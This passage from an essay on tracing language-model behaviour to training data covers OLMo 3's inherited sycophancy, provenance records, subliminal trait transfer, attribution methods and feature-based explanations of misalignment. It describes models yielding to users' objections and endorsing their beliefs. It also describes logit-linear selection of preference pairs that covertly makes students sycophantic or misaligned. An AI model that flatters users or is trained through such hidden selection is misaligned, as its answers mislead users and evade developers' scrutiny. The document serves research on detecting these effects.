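The contrast between chosen and rejected answers was essential. Training on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to only 21%, while six other methods that use both kinds of answer matched or exceeded DPO. The teachers were Qwen models and the student was OLMo, so the theorem about shared starting weights doesn't apply. The answers also still had meaningful content, so a deferential tone too faint for the judge to notice could be enough to raise the rate.

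### A ranking of examples against a record of authors

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the responsible pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's probe, which had worked well on harmful requests with a word limit. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, almost a quarter of the data, but the model gave in as often as before.

This doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong. In another test, 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the Qwen-written half produced nearly the full effect, so enough data remained after the removal for the model to learn the habit. A fairer test of a ranking is to train on its top examples and compare the effect with that of a random sample. The researchers did this with a different method and 25,000 pairs. The top-ranked pairs raised the rate less than 3 points more than random pairs did, and with Ai2's own training settings there was no difference.

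If every pair contributes a little, ranking the pairs can't single out a few that are responsible. One line in a training record, naming the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, explains more than a score for each of 260,000 pairs. It also suggests a remedy, which is to use teachers that give in about equally often. The line is useful only because someone measured how the two teachers behave, and it counts as a causal explanation because the researchers changed the teachers and retrained.

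Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO, but rose to 27.0% when Blank and colleagues repeated the training with answers from the Qwen pair. They couldn't check whether the original teachers' behaviour explained the fall, because the data had no record of which model wrote each answer.

### What the record needs

A list that only names the generating models, roughly what the EU requires in its public summary, would have been identical for the student that gave in 38% of the time and the one that gave in 0.6% of the time. The record also needs to show which model wrote each answer and whether that answer was chosen or rejected. When many models contribute, a developer needs to count each model's chosen and rejected answers to work out the average sycophancy of each group.

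If someone has changed how a model behaves, a provenance record needs more than the model's name. GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the owl-preferring teacher's data and the control data, so the record needs the exact system prompt to tell them apart. For a fine-tuned teacher, it also needs the fine-tuning data. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using synthetic documents, then moved the sentences about bears from the end of each document to the start. Teachers trained on the reordered documents had about as strong a preference but passed on much less of it. Testing a teacher's behaviour may therefore not reveal how much a student will inherit. Hadley and Gultepe found that students also differed internally depending on whether the teacher's preference came from a prompt or a direct change to its activations, even when the preference was the same.

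An auditor can sometimes check the recorded system prompt against the dataset. Hu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a dataset is more probable under the system prompt that generated it than under any other. Their method searches for that prompt. They tested it on number sequences from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the recovered prompt included the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also worked on some datasets from which students had learned nothing. However, the auditor needs the weights of a suitable model, and the proof assumes unfiltered data, so failing to find a suspicious prompt wouldn't prove that none was used.

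The same data can affect different students very differently, as in the cat experiment, where the figures were 87% and 3%. Predicting the result also requires knowing the student's base model and training settings, which are not part of the data's history.

Even a detailed record can miss the cause. A developer may not know that a model wrote some of the web pages it crawled, or may hide a teacher, in which case only tests on the student could reveal it. A model can also influence a dataset without writing any of it. In logit-linear selection, someone takes existing preference pairs and scores each by how much a system prompt $s$ would push a model $\pi$ towards the chosen answer:

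$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $r^+$ the chosen answer and $r^-$ the rejected one. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs can make it behave as if it had received the system prompt. Hu and colleagues used this method to select subsets of a public preference dataset that made students sycophantic or misaligned, including students from other model families. A record of who wrote each answer could be entirely accurate and still omit this selection, so it should also name any model that filtered or judged the data and include that model's instructions.

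The remaining gap is that people may not think to measure the right traits. Blank and colleagues could connect OLMo 3's behaviour to its teachers because they already suspected sycophancy and tested nine teachers for it. A student may also acquire a trait similar to its teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found in experiments with 30 favourite colours that preferences spread within clusters of related traits. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known quirks could therefore miss what the student learned.

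## How far the origin of data explains behaviour

Reading a model's training data may not be enough to explain its behaviour, even when the model learned that behaviour from the data. OLMo 3 learned to give in to objections from answers that looked harmless, and a record of which models wrote those answers explained more about the habit than their content did. People who call for open training data often hope that anyone who reads the right part of it will be able to explain a model's behaviour, and this case counts against that hope.

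### One dataset, many possible models

A model with random weights produces gibberish, so a trained model must have acquired its abilities in training. But data is only one of the things that determine the result:

$$\text{behaviour} = f\big(\theta(D, A, r),\, p\big)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $A$ the training method and the model's design, $r$ the random choices made during training, and $p$ the prompt. Behaviour can change even if $D$ stays the same. For example, preference training on the Qwen answers made OLMo give in much more often than plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers did. Different random seeds can also change behaviour.

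Even fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated part of OLMo 2's training from the same saved model, with the same data in the same order, and the results still varied. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many processors.

Whether the data explains a behaviour depends on which models are being compared. If a company trains two models on the same web crawl and only one of them flatters its users, the crawl can't explain the difference. But it can explain why both models write English, since a crawl of Portuguese pages would have produced models that write Portuguese.

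### Reading trillions of tokens

Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pre-training tokens are about 4.4 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to read them. People therefore search the data instead, and they find only what they think to search for. Lindqvist's developer searched for the chatbot's sentence, but had no reason to search for reports of a trial in which Lindqvist was only a witness.

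Some influential text is hard to anticipate. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for training data that helps a model learn to continue repeated sequences. The top-ranked samples included XML files, database rows and the letters "Aczg" repeated over and over.

Readers can also find a training text but misjudge what the model learned from it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on simple statements of fact tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts. This is how the trial reports produced the false claim about Lindqvist.

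### Two copies or two halves

A developer who could read all the training data and knew what the model had learned from it might still find no single document responsible for an answer. Suppose two web pages state that an invented botanist died in the same harbour town, and a user asks where she died. Either page is enough to teach the model the answer. Now suppose that one page names the town where she died, another says which county the town is in, and the user asks for the county. The model needs both pages if no others help. The table gives invented figures for how often it answers correctly.

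| | Two copies of a fact | Two halves of a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on neither page | 2% | 2% |
| Trained on one page | 95% | 2% |
| Trained on both pages | 97% | 97% |
| Loss from removing one page | 2 points | 95 points |
| Loss from removing both pages | 95 points | 95 points |

Leave-one-out gives almost no credit to either of two copies of a document, even when the pair is responsible for nearly all of the model's success. When the model needs two documents that each contain half of the information, leave-one-out gives each one full credit, so the scores add up to 190 points when the actual effect is 95. Influence functions can fail in the same way, because they score each document separately and researchers then add up the scores.

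The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the credit differently. It adds the documents in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Each page gets 47.5 points in both cases, which might be a fair way to divide a payment between two authors. But an engineer who wants to remove the answer needs to know that deleting one page works for the halves and does almost nothing for the copies.

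### Grammar without direct examples

A model can also learn a rule from thousands of sentences that give only indirect evidence for it. Researchers can test this by deleting every example of a grammatical construction from the training data and retraining the model. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this for phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural noun.

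One study trained small models on 100 million tokens of text, in which it had detected 2,448 phrases like "a beautiful five days". To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the items. Models trained on all the text passed about 70%, and models trained without the detected phrases still passed 47%.

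A few examples that the filter missed are unlikely to explain this, because adding 300 scrambled phrases to the data made the models hardly any better at the scrambled pattern.

Misra and Mahowald then removed related constructions too. The models assigned the unseen phrases lower probability when the training data also lacked expressions like "a few days" and sentences like "6 months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing a much larger random set of sentences lowered the probability less. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more similar to the target phrases, made almost no difference. These effects were smaller when the original phrases stayed in the data, so direct and indirect evidence can partly replace each other.

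Abhinav Patil and colleagues extended this approach to fifteen grammatical phenomena, using Wikipedia text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which calls the method "filtered corpus training", reports that the filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of grammar.

Sindlinger and colleagues found much larger effects, but they had chosen phenomena because they seemed to depend on specific examples. A model trained without any sentences containing words like "himself" has little evidence of how those words work. How much indirect evidence remains depends on how broadly researchers define direct evidence.

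Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the indirect evidence for Patil's fifteen phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used influence functions to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and set aside those that contained it. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths, with similarly common words.

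Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. For the five phenomena that were common enough, the researchers also tried deleting 60,000 sentences that did contain the phenomenon, which lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect evidence did.

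One test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One training sentence that helped was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The filter did not classify it as direct evidence because it has no relative clause like "who can sell some couch", but it connects "themselves" to a plural subject.

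The largest falls in accuracy were generally on phenomena the models had barely learned. Accuracy on one was only 31% before the deletion, so the retraining may mostly have shifted the models' preferences for the artificial test sentences. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, repeating each sentence up to 100 times. For example, a test might check whether a model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself", where "wug" is the invented word. The inserted sentence could be the correct test sentence itself, one with the same structure ("wug is painting herself"), or one with a different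 structure ("wug judges her work").

The models learned from the correct test sentence. For some phenomena, they did not learn even from sentences with the same structure, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

These findings are compatible with Misra and Mahowald's because the tasks differed. Oba and colleagues' models had to learn a property of one new word from a sentence repeated at most 100 times, whereas Misra and Mahowald's models could learn a general pattern from tens of thousands of sentences made of familiar words. Indirect evidence may work only when there is a lot of it, which would also make its effect hard to trace to any one document.

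### Facts that survive the removal of their sources

Facts should be easier to trace than grammar, because a single sentence can state a fact completely. Nadkarni and colleagues looked for facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that OLMo 2 had learned between two checkpoints. They then repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint with some of the documents replaced.

They first replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names, which was 0.5–4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17.3–43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

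The model could have learned part of the answer earlier, since the researchers changed only 150 to 500 training steps. It could also have combined documents that mention only Paris with others that mention only France. Either way, a search for pages that mention both would have missed much of the data it learned the answer from.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested exam questions, which often have no pair of names to search for. They used BM25, a keyword search method, to find the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question and replaced them. For science questions that the smaller OLMo 2 model had learned, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Replacing documents chosen by a search for similar meaning had less effect, leaving accuracy at 59.4%.

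### Attribution to groups of documents

A defender of the original argument could reply that single documents are the wrong unit. Removing groups of training examples has had clear effects, as with Dai and colleagues' 60,000 sentences and the 30,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests. It also solves the problem of the two copies, if both are in the same group.

Choosing which group of documents to remove is difficult because even 300 documents can form about $2 \times 10^{90}$ different groups, too many to test. Researchers usually score documents one at a time and remove the highest-scoring ones, but two copies of a page can both score too low to be removed.

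A provenance record can help here because it lets researchers group documents by website, author or generating model, as Blank and colleagues did for OLMo 3, before computing any scores.

A group of 60,000 sentences is also too large for most people to read, so it needs a description before it can explain much. Dai and colleagues counted how many of each filter's structural conditions a sentence met. For the eleven phenomena where influential and random sentences could be compared, the influential ones met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Related phenomena also shared more of their evidence than unrelated ones, with an average overlap of 11.7% compared with 5.8%.

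Dai and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on grammar because linguistics gives researchers a vocabulary for describing it, which helps them judge whether an unexpected example is meaningful or just noise. There is no equally developed theory of flattery, so unexpected examples are harder to judge when studying that behaviour.

Sometimes a property of the whole dataset best explains a model's behaviour. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found three phases in how models learn to compare entities. In controlled experiments, the composition of the training data determined which phases appeared and when. This kind of explanation relies on proportions in the data, which nobody could discover by reading individual documents.

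### The data behind one component

Researchers can also try to explain one component of the model instead of a whole behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this mechanistic data attribution. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and focused on a type called the induction head. If "Marta Lindqvist" appears early in a text and "Marta" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lindqvist" more probable as the next word.

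Their method adapts the influence function:

$$I_{\text{head}}(z) = -\nabla_h L(z)^\top H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}$$

The gradients and the curvature cover only the head's own weights, $h$. The function $f_{\text{probe}}$ replaces the loss on a particular answer and measures how well the head performs its task on test sequences. A positive score means training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

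Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They changed at most 10% of the samples, and only during the stretch of training in which the heads form. Removing the most influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

The models eventually reached similar scores either way. Induction heads also kept developing when the researchers randomly left out 95% of the samples in that stretch. Influential samples were spread evenly through the training data, although the heads appeared quite suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are a "collective property" of the training data.

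The top-ranked samples therefore help explain when a head appears, but not why the model has one. A better explanation for why it has one is that repetition is common in almost all text, so a component that predicts repeats is useful almost everywhere.

The researchers also had a language model identify patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate similar data. Adding this synthetic text raised the head scores by about 10–16% by the end of the stretch. For the largest model, patterns taken from the smallest model worked better than its own. The repetitive structure seems to matter much more than the topic of any particular document.

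When the induction heads became stronger or weaker, so did the model's ability to use earlier parts of a long text. This supports the theory that they contribute to that ability, although the repetitive data could also have improved it another way. For the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers only inspected the top-ranked samples and did not retrain the models.

Mechanistic data attribution must start from a known component, and nobody has identified one for most of the behaviours that worry developers. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to avoid this requirement. They used 75 internal features of a small Llama model to fit a linear formula that predicts how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't". They then took a single training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how the formula's coefficients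 changed.

Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on the full set. But the formula is a poor model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it classified 69.6% correctly, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. Its margin over the baseline was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. Explaining how data changes this formula therefore only partly explains how data changes the model.

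### Villains in the pre-training data

Vetter and colleagues made Gemma 3 misaligned using a feature that responds to requests for a chatbot to adopt an "uncensored" or "evil" persona. Of the web documents they searched, those about villains activated it most strongly. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical text on many subjects, so a filter that looked for harmful topics would probably miss much of this text.

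The researchers also fine-tuned models on the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated each feature, and 21 of the 23 features tested became more active.

A document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, just as someone who knows what a villain is can recognise one in an unfamiliar story.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach a persona learned in pre-training to the role of assistant. If so, the behaviour would require both the fine-tuning data and the stories that taught the model the persona, and leave-one-out could give each full credit. A developer would still have good reason to blame the fine-tuning data, because it is much easier to remove than every story about a villain.

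### Explanations from inside the model

It is also possible to explain a behaviour without consulting the training data. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied two OpenAI models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each internal feature $i$, they estimated how much it contributed to an answer:

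$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ the model's activations on the prompt, $\bar a$ their average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a$. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable. The researchers compared scores for good and bad answers to the same prompts.

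The same feature ranked first for both models. It was named "provocative" because it responds most strongly to heated political argument. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Someone who read examples of the two behaviours would be unlikely to guess that they shared this feature.

Strengthening a feature can show that it is able to produce a behaviour, but a different feature may cause that behaviour in practice. Vetter and colleagues found that suppressing the features that best induced misalignment in aligned Qwen and Gemma 2 models did not reliably reduce it in misaligned ones. Suppressing a different Gemma 2 feature cut misaligned answers to around 1%.

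Researchers can test explanations based on internal features without retraining, even on open-weight models whose data is secret. Explanations based on data take longer to test, but a developer can use them to decide what to change before training the next model. A full account would need to show, first, that removing the data weakens the feature and, second, that weakening the feature reduces the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues have good evidence for the second link but none for the first. Chen and colleagues, who studied induction heads, have good evidence for the first link and weaker evidence for the second.

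In the Lindqvist case, an engineer might find a feature that connects her name with fraud convictions and suppress it without knowing about the three hundred news reports. That could stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, but the company's next model could learn it from the same reports.
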